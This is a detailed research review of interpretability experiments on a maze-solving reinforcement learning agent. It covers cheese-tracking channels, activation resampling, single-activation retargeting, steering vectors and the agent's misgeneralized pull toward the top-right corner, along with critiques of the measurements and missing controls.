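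Mini and colleagues report that the network did not learn a single goal, which favors the three sceptics. It is harder to say who was right about the rest, because the questionnaire included no way to distinguish several goals from something weirder. Some questions were even about what the team would conclude, and one reader wrote "conclude what you want" in answer to these.

The forecasts about behavior are easier to check. One reader, who had heard a little about the results, expected the mouse to go to the top right unless the cheese was within about five squares. This prediction is close to what the follow-up found in empty mazes, but too strict for ordinary ones, where the mouse sometimes goes to cheese much farther away. The same reader expected straight-line distance to matter, and wrongly expected the number of steps not to.

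Another reader gave a 90% chance that the mouse would prefer cheese that was close to the corner in straight-line distance, which turned out to be the strongest effect. The same reader gave only a 35% chance that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when the decision square was close to the corner. The researchers had expected that effect and were surprised when the first regression showed the opposite.

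Some forecasts remain unresolved. One reader was 75% confident that, in very large mazes with cheese in the top-left or bottom-right corner, the mouse would reach it less than a third of the time within the number of steps it usually needs when the cheese is in the top right. The reader later asked for figures on such corners, and Turner replied that the team hadn't answered all of its own questions.

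## Where does the network represent the cheese, and how does that become a move?

### Channel 55

We can tell from the mouse's choices that the position of the cheese influences it, but not which parts of the network carry that influence. Mini and colleagues looked for those parts among the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network. They built a maze editor linked to a display of the activations, so they could move the cheese and see which activations changed.

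Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, looked through the channels that changed when cheese was present. Channel 55 stood out because its values were positive where the cheese was, usually around 0.6, and negative elsewhere, usually around −0.2. If the cheese moved left, the positive patch moved left too. Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and its behavior otherwise seemed unchanged.

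Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven "cheese-tracking channels" that follow the cheese in this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Because so many channels carry the same information, it makes sense that removing one had only a small effect.

We should expect the network to have such channels. The cheese is a small yellow patch in the picture, and convolutions preserve the picture's layout, so a filter that responds to yellow would produce a map with a bright spot at the cheese. The later layers still might not use that map, or might use other information in the same channels.

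### Activation resampling

To find out what the later layers get from these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze, a technique called activation resampling. Suppose the mouse is in maze A. The researchers generate a maze B with different walls but the cheese at the same place in the picture, run the network on B and record the eleven channels' activations. Then they run the network on A up to the same layer, overwrite the eleven channels with the recorded values, leave the other 117 channels unchanged and run the remaining layers.

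If the eleven channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, this swap should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in A and B. If B has its cheese somewhere else, the mouse should act as if the cheese in A had moved there.

Mini and colleagues tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The swap changed the network's most probable move in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

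The 40% is hard to judge on its own. Even if the channels completely controlled the mouse's pursuit of cheese, the figure would be well below 100%, because the new position is often down the same branch as the old one, and the mouse often ignores cheese. A changed move also doesn't necessarily mean the mouse heads for the new position. In most of the published examples where the new activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse went to the top right instead.

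The 11% is more informative, because it should be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position. A second experiment also suggests that they carry other information. For 30 mazes, the researchers computed the move probabilities at every open square before and after resampling, and averaged the size of the change. They did the same for eleven other channels chosen at random, and for two channels individually.

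| Activations replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 only | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 only, chosen at random | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Swapping the cheese-tracking channels causes an average change about 70% as large when the cheese is in the same place as when it is in a random place. This same-place change is even larger than the change from swapping the other channels, about which the researchers had made no claim. Turner found these results somewhat weaker than expected.

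Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly affect moves in general, and the comparison between channels 55 and 52 supports this. That would explain why 0.88% is higher than 0.60%, but not why it isn't close to zero. They also suggest that the average is a poor measure because it treats many tiny changes the same as a few large ones at important squares. A reader proposed giving more weight to squares where the mouse spends more time.

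These channels mainly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else that has a weaker effect on the moves. The cheese's position in the other maze makes a clear difference for these channels but not for the controls, and the difference is large at decision squares.

The activations around the cheese may also reflect the walls near it, which differ between mazes A and B. By this layer, each activation depends on a fairly large patch of the picture. A pixel in the corner can affect 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and one in the middle can affect 100.

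### Do the eleven channels do the same job?

The later layers use these channels differently, although the channels look alike when visualized. When the researchers overwrote single activations to redirect the mouse, channel 88 worked much like channel 55, while channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right. Ulisse Mini also used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output, and found that the rest of the network uses channels 55 and 42 very differently.

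This might help explain why the mouse is more likely to go for cheese near the corner. If some channels influence the moves only when the cheese is in certain places, more channels steer the mouse toward cheese in those places. Nobody has shown that this causes the pattern, though.

In the discussion of the first post, a reader asked why Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode where the cheese is. Grietzer replied that different channels seem to start computations that each encourage going to the cheese, but under slightly different conditions. Turner replied that a motivation must ultimately consist of ordinary computations, and that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network that draws the mouse toward wherever the cheese is. On that definition, channel 55 belongs to the motivation,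 but it could still just encode where the cheese is while later weights produce the attraction.

Channels that respond to only one object this deep in a network may also be specific to games with a single goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, examined a smaller network of the same family in Heist, another Procgen game. In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, which open locks on the way to a gem. Some channels in the first layer detected only blue keys, only red keys or only the gem. In later convolutional layers, individual channels responded to all of these objects, and a channel's average activation depended on which object was the target.

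### Earlier layers

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for the cheese in earlier layers of a maze network from the same set. In the first layer, channels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none responded specifically at the mouse or the cheese. In a convolutional layer of the second large block, several channels responded near the mouse, but none responded only at the cheese. They suggest that the network may ignore the cheese at this stage because its position varied little in training, or that the map there may be too coarse.

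Neither suggestion seems necessary. The cheese affects the mouse's moves, so the network must carry the cheese's position past this point in some form, possibly across several channels at once. Trim and Grayston's second method supports this. They compared all 64 channel values at each location in the first layer, grouped similar locations, and found groups that corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. So the cheese was already distinguishable in the first layer, although no single channel showed it.

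They applied the same method to the layer with channel 55, where it worked much worse. One grouping algorithm put most points into a single group and each remaining point in its own group. This neither confirms nor refutes Mini and colleagues' finding of eleven cheese-tracking channels, which came from moving the cheese and seeing which activations moved with it.

### Channels that mean "go up"

The cheese's location alone doesn't determine which way the mouse should turn. In 2023, a participant in ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, looked for the direction signal in the last convolutional layer of the same network. This layer also has 128 channels, but they are numbered separately, so its channel 7 is unrelated to the channel 7 that tracks the cheese.

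The researcher made two mazes that differed by a single wall. In one, the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese, and in the other it had to go right. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't explain the different moves. Across the two mazes and their rotations, channel 121's activations added up to more than 35 in the two cases where the path led up, and to at most 10.4 in the other six.

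In mazes like the training mazes, with the cheese in the historical goal region, a sum above 30 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the sum was above 30 at a decision square, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese and toward the top right.

Channel 73 does the same for "right". At decision squares where its sum was above 30, the results were as follows.

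| | Cheese in the historical goal region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes right, toward the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| Mouse goes right, toward the corner | 0% | 65% |
| Mouse doesn't go right | 2% | 2% |

The later layers respond to the channel in the same way in both columns. The columns differ in whether "right" is the way to the cheese. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares in training-like mazes tend to be closer to the cheese, and the researcher did not correct for this.

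To test whether channel 121 causes upward moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner. Going up is rarely useful in these mazes, so removing a signal to go up should help. The unedited mouse found the cheese in 40% of the mazes and the edited mouse in 52%. In 15.7% of the mazes only the edited mouse found it, and in 3.5% only the unedited one did.

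This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up, but the edit doesn't fix goal misgeneralization. The researcher chose mazes where the push was likely to do harm. In mazes where the cheese is above the mouse, the same edit would presumably make the mouse worse at finding it.

Other channels in this layer seem to represent "left", "down" or combinations such as "down or left", though the researcher checked only channels 121 and 73 on many random mazes. Setting sixteen of the most important channels to zero in one maze changed the network's probabilities a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The direction signal, like the cheese signal, is spread over many channels. The zeroing test was crude because some of these channels are never close to zero in normal operation.

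The researcher hypothesizes that many components inside the network each support a particular move, some because it leads to the cheese and others because it leads to the top right. The last layers add up this support, and the mouse usually makes the move with the largest total. This hypothesis fits shard theory well, but it would also fit a single goal pursued with unreliable direction signals. It also doesn't explain why the channels respond to the route to the top right at all. The researcher guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and that training stopped before the first habit had disappeared.

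Finally, the dense layers, in which every input can affect every output, turn the channels into 15 scores. The maze has only five actions, but there are 15 scores because Langosco and colleagues used the same design for all their games. Three outputs mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down and seven mean staying put. The probability of a move is the total probability of its outputs.

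The two sets of findings are not yet connected. Mini and colleagues write that they don't yet deeply understand how the later layers use any of the cheese-tracking channels. An obvious test would be to resample those channels and see whether channels 121 and 73 change to match the new cheese position, but neither project reports doing this.

### "Up" or "toward the corner"?

The network has channels for "go up" and "go right", so Trim and Grayston tested whether its pull toward the corner is only a tendency to make those two moves. In a maze without cheese, the network gave going up a probability of more than 80%, which fits both a tendency to go up and an attraction to the corner. They then built a maze where the mouse could go either up or left, and only left brought it closer to the corner. The network gave going left a probability of 96%.

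In that maze, at least, the network took account of where the corridors led. A fixed preference for up and right would have failed. But this was one choice in one maze, and a network can get one turn right by responding to nearby walls. We would need to test many such mazes, with detours of different lengths, to find out how far ahead the network takes the walls into account.

Trim and Grayston also considered whether the mouse treats the top right corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. In one maze, the mouse moved away from the cheese and toward the top right, even though a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the picture affects the output, was bright around the cheese. If the corner were a stop, the mouse should head for the cheese once it gets there. But when they started the mouse in that corner, with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left, it went down with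 a probability of about 51% and left with less than 10%.

### How far can the signal travel?

Only the layers after the edited one can compute a route to the new target, so the number of these layers limits what kind of route-finding they can do.

Each of the three large blocks has five convolutions, and the edited layer comes after the third convolution of the second block. Eight convolutions therefore come before it (5 + 3) and seven come after it (2 + 5). Trim and Grayston also count eight up to this layer.

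Each convolution uses 3-by-3 filters, so it can pass information only to neighboring activations. As the activation maps get coarser, each step between neighbors covers more of the maze.

| Position in the network | Convolutions | Map size | Maze squares per step | Total reach in squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edited layer | 1 | 64 by 64 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Before the edited layer | 5 | 32 by 32 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
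| Before the edited layer | 2 | 16 by 16 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| After the edited layer | 3 | 16 by 16 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| After the edited layer | 4 | 8 by 8 | 3.1 | 12.5 |

An edited activation can influence the last convolutional layer up to about 17 squares away in any direction, and pooling adds a square or two. That is most of the width of a 25 by 25 maze, but the mouse has to follow the corridors rather than a straight line. Getting from the bottom left to the top right takes at least 48 moves, and many more if the route winds. The mouse only has to choose its next move, but the right choice at a fork can depend on a wall dozens of moves away.

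*Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks* (2018) describes a convolutional network that carries out the textbook search, marking squares one step farther out with each layer. With *d* layers, it detects a path through a maze only if the shortest one is at most *d* steps long. *Generation of Paths in a Maze using a Deep Network without Learning* (2020) presents another network that finds paths layer by layer. On a grid *n* squares wide, it usually needed between *n* and 2*n* layers, but an extremely winding path took about 4.5*n*. For a grid 25 squares wide, that means 25 to 50 layers usually and more than 110 for the extremely winding path.

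Depth also matters in trained networks, although they might find shortcuts that these designed ones don't use. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) reports that eight convolutions were enough for information to cross its small mazes, and twelve for its large ones. Accuracy kept improving in deeper networks, so further layers were useful even after information could cross the whole maze.

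Seven convolutions are therefore too few to trace a long, winding route one square at a time from the edited spot back to the mouse. The larger steps in the last block don't solve this, because each activation there covers about three by three squares, usually including walls as well as open floor. A signal that simply spread between neighboring activations would pass through walls. To keep to the corridors, the network would have to store which nearby squares connect in its channels and check this at each step.

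This doesn't rule out every way of finding the right route. The dense layers come after the convolutions and can combine information from anywhere in the maze. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues found in *Impoola* (2025) that the first dense layer holds about 84% of the parameters in the standard version of the network. The mouse's network has wider convolutional layers, so the share is lower, but still large. A few dense layers can't follow a path step by step either, but they could combine a target's position with route information computed by the convolutions.

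There is some evidence that the dense layers don't have to do much of this. The high values of channel 121 appear only around the mouse, so by the last convolutional layer the network has already placed a "go up" signal there. Trumpp and colleagues also trained networks that averaged each channel down to a single number before the dense layers. These networks did better across the Procgen games overall, although their dense layers no longer received a map. The evidence from the Heist network is more mixed. According to *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, probes read the right direction with 52% accuracy from its last convolutional layer and 67% from its second dense layer. But that network has only five convolutions, so its dense layers may have more to do.

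The network could also work out routes in the layers before the edit. Since the maze has no loops, every other square lies down exactly one of the branches leaving the mouse's position. At a fork, for example, the network could label every square down one branch "up" and every square down the other "right". Each square's label would then be the correct first move towards it. The edit would only have to mark a square as the target, and later layers could use that square's label to choose the move.

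Trim and Grayston saw a hint of this in the second convolutional layer, where a "mouse goes right" pattern seemed to extend along one path and a "mouse goes up" pattern along another, though they describe the evidence as fuzzy. Before the edited layer, such patterns could spread only about eight squares from the mouse. Later convolutions could spread them farther while also passing on the target's position, but even all fifteen convolutions are few compared with a path of 48 moves or more.

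Another possibility, about which Trim and Grayston only speculate, is that the network may first simplify the maze by deleting short dead ends from its representation. A network in *Deep learning long-range information in undirected graphs with wave networks* (2018) appears to have learned to solve mazes this way, gradually erasing everything not on the path between the two endpoints. This can be fast, because each pass can shorten all the dead ends at once. But the early layers of the mouse's network work on the original picture, so they would treat a corridor as a dead end even if a later edit puts the target there. If the network erases dead ends, edits should tend to fail for targets inside them, even targets only a few squares from the mouse.

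## How far can the agent be redirected by changing one activation?

When the cheese moves, the positive patch in channel 55 moves with it. Alex Turner guessed that moving the positive values by hand would therefore move the mouse. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that he tried this before writing down a prediction, contrary to the project's usual practice. The edit often worked, but much better for some squares than for others.

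### The edit, step by step

The researcher first picks any open square as the target and finds the activation that covers it. The game grid is 25 squares wide and the channel is 16 activations wide, so a square four fifths of the way across the grid matches an activation equally far across the channel, in its 13th column. Two adjacent squares sometimes share an activation, but parallel corridors in these mazes are at least two squares apart, which is just enough to give them separate activations.

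The researcher then sets that activation of channel 55 to +5.5 at every step of the run. The other activations in the layer, including the patch that marks the real cheese, keep their ordinary values.

The artificial signal is about nine times as strong as that patch. Mini and colleagues tried a range of strengths and chose the best by hand in a single maze (seed 0).

They also tried spreading the edit over several channels. One version sets the matching activation to +2.3 in each of seven channels they call effective (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113). Another sets it to +1.0 in all eleven cheese-tracking channels.

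In a further test, the researchers set channel 55's activation at the target to a large positive value and its other 255 activations to −0.2. This redirected the mouse about as well as changing one activation alone, so the channel's usual pattern of negative values seems to matter little for retargeting. The mouse was slightly less drawn to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement also erased the patch that marked it.

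The edit fails in some of the published examples. Mini and colleagues show four targets, and the mouse ignores the real cheese and goes to three of them, but doesn't go to the fourth. They then applied the same edits to fifteen mazes of the same size. In some of these, the mouse's most probable route didn't change, and for targets far from its usual route it tended to go to the historical goal region instead. For the eleven-channel edit, they published the first three mazes they generated, without selecting for good results, and one was hard to retarget.

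### Scoring a route

To measure the effect of an edit without watching videos, Mini and colleagues use the normalized path probability. If the shortest route from the mouse's starting square to a target has *t* steps, and the network gives the correct moves probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ, the score is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

This score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. Suppose a target is four steps away and the correct moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. The chance of making all four in a row is their product, about 0.29, and the score is the fourth root of that product, about 0.73. Without the root, distant squares would almost always score worse than near ones because their routes have more steps. Taking the root corrects for this, so a route on which every correct move has probability 0.9 scores 0.9 regardless of its length.

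In a retargetability heatmap, each square's color shows the score for reaching that square when the edit targets it. A 13 by 13 maze has 97 open squares, so its heatmap combines the results of 97 separate edits. The cheese was removed from these mazes to reduce variation, so the scores don't measure how well an edit competes with real cheese elsewhere in the maze.

On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gives an average score of 0.647 over all open squares, and editing all eleven channels gives 0.695. Each score is the chance that the mouse walks straight to a target if every correct move on the route has the same probability, which is different from a success rate.

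| Probability of each correct move | Target 5 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 1 in 29 billion |
| 0.647 | 11% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.695 | 16% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |

Twenty steps is not far in such a maze, since even the most direct route between opposite corners takes 24 steps. The table also shows that the gain from editing all eleven channels, from 0.647 to 0.695, makes a direct walk of twenty steps about four times as likely.

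The 0.647 is an average over many squares, so individual routes can score higher or lower. If half the squares scored 0.95 and the other half 0.344, the average would still be 0.647. For targets twenty steps away, the mouse would then walk straight to those in the better half 36% of the time and almost never to the others. The heatmaps show large differences between squares, so a split like this is closer to the truth than a uniform 0.647.

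A mouse with a low score can also still reach its destination. For example, a mouse that stands still half the time and otherwise always makes the correct move scores only 0.5, and its chance of covering twenty steps without a pause is about one in a million. But it always gets there, taking about 40 moves on average, counting pauses, and an episode allows 500.

A route can also score high even though the mouse rarely follows it. Suppose a route has nineteen easy steps with a probability of 0.95 each and one fork where the mouse takes the correct branch only 1% of the time. The score is 0.76, higher than either average above. This is a real concern in mazes with long corridors, because the corridors add many easy steps that keep the score high despite a failure at the fork.

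### Where the edit fails

The easiest squares to target lie on or near the route from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner, which Mini and colleagues call the top-right path. They applied the seven-channel edit in 100 mazes and averaged the scores of all squares at each distance from the path. The average is about 0.9 on the path, falls below 0.3 by 25 steps away, and stays around 0.2 out to about 50 steps. The averages at long distances are noisier because only large mazes have squares that far away.

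The high scores on the path are weak evidence of the edit's effect, because the mouse usually goes that way anyway. Mini and colleagues also divided the score with the edit by the score without it. This ratio is highest near the path, at about 5, and stays above 1 at every distance, so the edit makes the mouse more likely to go to the target even when the target is far from the path.

For distant squares, though, the increase may make no practical difference. If an edit raises the score of a 25-step route from 0.1 to 0.2, a direct walk becomes more than 30 million times as likely, but its probability is still far below one in a trillion. A ratio above 1 therefore shows that the later layers respond to the edit, but it doesn't show that the mouse reaches the target.

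The layout of the mazes probably explains part of the decline. The mazes have no loops, so a mouse that has left the top-right path can reach the corner only by turning back. If the target is 25 steps off the path, the edit has to outweigh any attraction to the corner again at each of those steps, because the network has no memory.

The average score also falls as mazes get larger, for all three versions of the edit. This may be the same effect, since larger mazes have more squares far from the path. Mini and colleagues had the opposite impression in their first post, because the largest of their three unselected examples seemed easier to retarget than the others.

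At a given maze size, the eleven-channel edit works best and the single-channel edit worst, although the single channel gets the largest value. Adding the signal to more of the channels that normally carry it therefore helps more than making it very strong in one.

### Moving the real cheese

Editing the cheese-tracking channels is meant to make the later layers respond as if the cheese were at the target. For comparison, Mini and colleagues left the network unedited, put real cheese at each square, and computed the same scores. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of their edits.

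They conclude that the network has circuits for seeking cheese beyond those that use the eleven channels. This is plausible, since Grietzer and Turner chose the channels by eye and could easily have missed a weaker signal spread over many others. Another possible reason is that the edit imitates cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a patch with its own shape and strength in each channel, while the edit puts the same number at one position in all eleven.

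Activation resampling could help distinguish between these explanations. If the eleven channels had the values they take when real cheese is at the target, any remaining shortfall would have to come from elsewhere in the network. Mini and colleagues resampled these channels in other experiments but don't report a heatmap of this kind.

The comparison also shows that even a perfect imitation of cheese would not bring this mouse to every square, because the mouse often ignores real cheese that is far from the top-right corner.

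In a larger network, information left outside the edit might cancel its effect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that chose moves in a grid described in text. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a version of the grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. They edited one layer at a time, at four kinds of position in the text, including the whole description of the grid. The model's chosen action didn't change in any of the 456 runs. One possible reason is that later layers could still get the original positions from parts of the text that the researchers hadn't edited. Editing a single layer therefore doesn't redirect every grid-navigating agent as easily as it redirects the mouse.

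### The far corners of large mazes

The only published success rates for the edits are Turner's off-the-cuff estimates, made without running the statistics. Before the results came out, a reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner of the largest mazes while the cheese stayed in the top right. In the discussion of the first post, Turner estimated about 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, with roughly eleven edited activations. Turner also thought that subtracting the cheese vector, the difference in activations between a maze with the cheese and the same maze without it, might raise the rates.

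The difference between the two corners is surprising, because nothing in the training task makes the top left easier to reach than the bottom right. Reflecting a maze across the diagonal from the mouse's start to the top-right corner swaps "up" with "right" and leaves the task unchanged. If the difference is real, it must come from something about this particular network, such as its random initial weights. A little support for it comes from the maze with seed 0, where Mini and colleagues found that retargeting worked reliably in the top half and less well in the bottom half. They thought the pattern held in other mazes too, but hadn't measured it when they wrote the post.

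The 14% may also be too high. The ARENA participant who found the "go up" channel tested the same network with real cheese in the bottom-right corner. In 25 by 25 mazes, the mouse found the cheese extremely rarely, according to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, so the main test of that channel used smaller mazes. If real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than any edit, an edit shouldn't succeed 14% of the time in those mazes. Turner may have been too optimistic, or may have counted a mouse that only got close to the corner, since the estimate was for "locally retargeting" the mouse.

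The forecasts that TurnTrout collected beforehand are hard to score for similar reasons. TurnTrout asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of squares in at least 75% of random mazes by editing at most 0.01% of the activations by hand. If the percentage refers to the edited layer, that limit is three activations, so the single-activation edit would qualify, but the eleven-activation edit would need the next limit, 0.1%. One reader gave a 15% chance of success at the 0.01% limit and 20% at the 0.1% limit. Another, who answered a version without the 75% requirement, gave 35% and 60%. Mini and colleagues did find a single-activation edit, but they didn't count the mazes in which it works. The first reader also noted that the answer depends on how precisely the mouse has to reach its target, because it is much easier to make the mouse move toward a distant square than to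 make it stop exactly there.

### Missing measurements and controls

The most useful missing measurement is how often the mouse reaches the target over a full episode of up to 500 steps, with the network edited at every step. This would count runs where the mouse is slow or recovers from a wrong turn as successes, and it would reveal runs that fail at one crucial fork. The ARENA participant measured success this way when testing the "go up" channel. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban, uses an even stricter standard. It tries to make the agent take a longer route than necessary, and counts an edit as successful only if the agent solves the whole level that way.

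The score for a route covers only the path to the target, so it doesn't show what the mouse does after it arrives. An edited mouse might stay at the target, wander around it or walk on toward the corner. In training, reaching the cheese ended the episode, so the network never had to choose a move from the cheese's own square. The scores also come from mazes without cheese, so they don't show how often an edited mouse would abandon its target for real cheese nearby.

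The strength of the edit also needs a better test. Mini and colleagues tuned the single-channel edit on the maze with seed 0, which they also used as an example. A strength chosen on one maze may not suit the others, so better tuning might improve the results. Including that maze in the evaluation can hardly distort an average over 100 mazes. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which compares ways of steering a small network along one of two routes through a grid, chooses the strength of each edit on separate validation data and fixes in advance which layers to edit.

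That study includes a random edit to the activations as a baseline, but Mini and colleagues don't report one for retargeting. The natural control would be to put +5.5 at the same position in a channel that doesn't track the cheese. The mouse follows the target as the researchers move it around the maze, so the edit clearly does more than disrupt the network. But a large enough value in many other channels might also attract the mouse to that part of the maze, so without the control it is hard to tell how much of the effect depends on the channel's usual role of tracking cheese.

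## Can adding or subtracting activations change what the agent wants, or only what it sees?

Setting an activation in channel 55 puts an artificial signal wherever the researcher chooses. Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse without selecting specific channels. They ran the network on two versions of a maze, took the difference between the activations, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations in later forward passes. Turner called these differences "motivational vectors", which suggests they change what the mouse is trying to reach. They might instead change which maze the later layers respond to, while the mouse's goals stay the same.

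### The cheese vector

The team's first steering vector was the cheese vector. They computed it with the mouse at its starting square, by taking all the activations of a layer about halfway through the network when the cheese was in the maze and subtracting the same layer's activations when it wasn't.

Their worked example is a network with only two activations in that layer. Suppose these are 1 and 3 when the maze contains cheese, and 0 and 2 when it doesn't. The cheese vector is then

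(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1)

If the mouse later reaches the top-right corner with the cheese in view, the activations would normally be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the remaining layers compute a move from these numbers.

Mini and colleagues subtracted the vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The median probability of moving toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly took the branch to the top right instead. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Adding the vector did almost nothing, although half the mazes started below 0.81, leaving room for an increase.

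The researchers worried that any disturbance this large might put the mouse off the cheese. When they added random numbers about as large as the vector's entries, the mouse's moves became somewhat incoherent, whereas with the cheese vector it still walks competently to the top right. The random numbers are a rather harsh comparison, though, because they presumably disturbed the whole map. The cheese affects only the activations near it, so the cheese vector is zero over much of the map. A fairer control is a cheese vector from a maze with its cheese somewhere else. The vector from the maze with seed 0 had no effect in the maze with seed 3, so the disturbance has to be in the right place.

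The subtraction also works in other networks. Turner predicted with 80% confidence that it would visibly work in at least seven of the other fourteen that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner reports in *Maze-solving agents* (2023) that it worked in every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese, although the result was less clean in some. The network trained with cheese always exactly in the corner ignores cheese anyway, and the one trained with cheese in a 2 by 2 region goes to it so rarely that the result is ambiguous.

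### How close is this to deleting the cheese?

While the mouse is at its starting square, the subtraction exactly deletes the cheese. Once the mouse moves, the deletion may no longer be exact.

But the network's structure makes it hold much more widely than that suggests. Up to the edited layer, anything in the picture can affect only activations within about eight squares of it. If the mouse and the cheese are more than about sixteen squares apart, horizontally or vertically, no activation in that layer depends on both, so moving the mouse doesn't change what the cheese contributes. If the starting square is also that far from the cheese, subtracting the vector leaves exactly the activations the network would compute for the same maze without cheese. The later layers receive information about the maze only through this layer, so they can't detect the cheese.

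At shorter distances the cancellation is only approximate. The network sets negative numbers to zero and keeps the largest number in each neighborhood, so the cheese's contribution can depend on whether the mouse is nearby. The subtraction should therefore resemble deleting the cheese least when the mouse is close to it or the maze is very small.

The published comparisons fit this. Mini and colleagues compared an edited mouse in a maze with cheese to an unedited mouse in the same maze without it. The two behaved the same at nearly every square in the mazes with seeds 0 and 12, but differently in a few other mazes. The paper's example is seed 7, from which the researchers conclude that hiding the cheese is an important part of what the vector does, but not all of it. However, that maze is only 5 by 5 squares, so the mouse, the cheese and the starting square are always close together. Some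 mismatch is likely there even if the vector does nothing but remove the cheese imperfectly.

The researchers compared hiding the cheese with subtracting the vector by eye in individual mazes, so we don't know how often the two conditions differ. A useful measure would be the average difference in move probabilities between them, broken down by maze size and by the mouse's distance from the cheese.

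Peli Grietzer suggested that the subtraction blinds the network to cheese at one location. If so, a cheese vector should work in a different maze only if the cheese is in the same place in the picture, whereas a vector that reduced the mouse's interest in cheese as such should work wherever the cheese is. The vector from seed 0 did work in seed 795, which has different walls but its cheese in the same place. Vectors often still worked when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction. This is roughly what one would expect if the subtraction blinds the network at one location, because each activation in the layer covers one and a half squares, so the patches of activation around two such positions largely overlap.

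Grietzer's idea may also explain why adding the vector does so little. If the later layers already respond to the cheese as strongly as they can, doubling its signal won't make them respond more. The retargeting edits weakly support this. When Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit to all eleven cheese-tracking channels, they settled on +1.0, not far above channel 55's usual activation of 0.6 at the cheese. But the explanation doesn't hold for the network trained with a 6 by 6 cheese region, where adding the vector did make the mouse more drawn to the cheese, at least in seed 0.

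### The top-right vector

A teammate doubted that this kind of arithmetic was generally useful, and told Turner that if it were, the maze network should have more than one such vector. Turner had looked for others in January 2023 and found none. The next attempt started from Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the very corner of the grid.

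Turner opened a corridor in a maze so that the maze's top-right reachable square was higher up. The top-right vector is the activations for the edited maze minus those for the original, with the mouse at the starting square in both. This first idea worked, though Turner had given it a 30% chance.

The order of the subtraction matters, but the paper gives it both ways. The main text subtracts the modified maze's activations from the original's, while the appendix does the reverse. Turner's post doesn't give a formula, but it lists the maze with the open corridor first, which suggests the appendix's order. That order also fits the results, since adding the vector then adds whatever the corridor contributes. In the main text's formula, the modified maze also has no cheese, whereas the post leaves the cheese in place.

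In the maze with seed 0, the mouse normally settles well short of the top-right corner, but it reaches the corner when the vector is added. Across the 100 test mazes, adding the vector made the mouse more likely to choose the branch to the top right. The effect is usually weaker in small mazes, and in one 3 by 3 maze there was none. In seed 0, adding half the vector had a small effect, and adding five or ten times the vector still gave mostly reasonable behavior. At twenty times, the mouse's moves stopped making sense.

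Subtracting the vector had almost no effect on how often the mouse went to the top right. "I wish I knew why," Turner wrote.

One reader of the post suggested that the vector changes how the network perceives the maze, not what it values. Suppose the mouse scores each square it could reach as *x* + *y*, the square's distance across plus its distance up, and adds 10 for the cheese. Cheese at (6, 6) scores 22. If the best other square within reach is (12, 8), which scores 20, the mouse goes to the cheese. If the vector then makes the mouse see a corridor to the corner at (12, 12), that square scores 24 and the mouse goes there instead, although its scoring rule hasn't changed.

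The reader called this formula oversimplified, but the structure of the network supports the general idea. While the mouse is far from the altered walls, adding the vector in the maze it came from produces exactly the activations that the network would compute if the corridor were there. Grietzer had already seen that a real corridor attracts the mouse. So the addition more or less has to work in that maze, and we learn little from it about whether the network contains a separate desire for the corner that one could strengthen or weaken.

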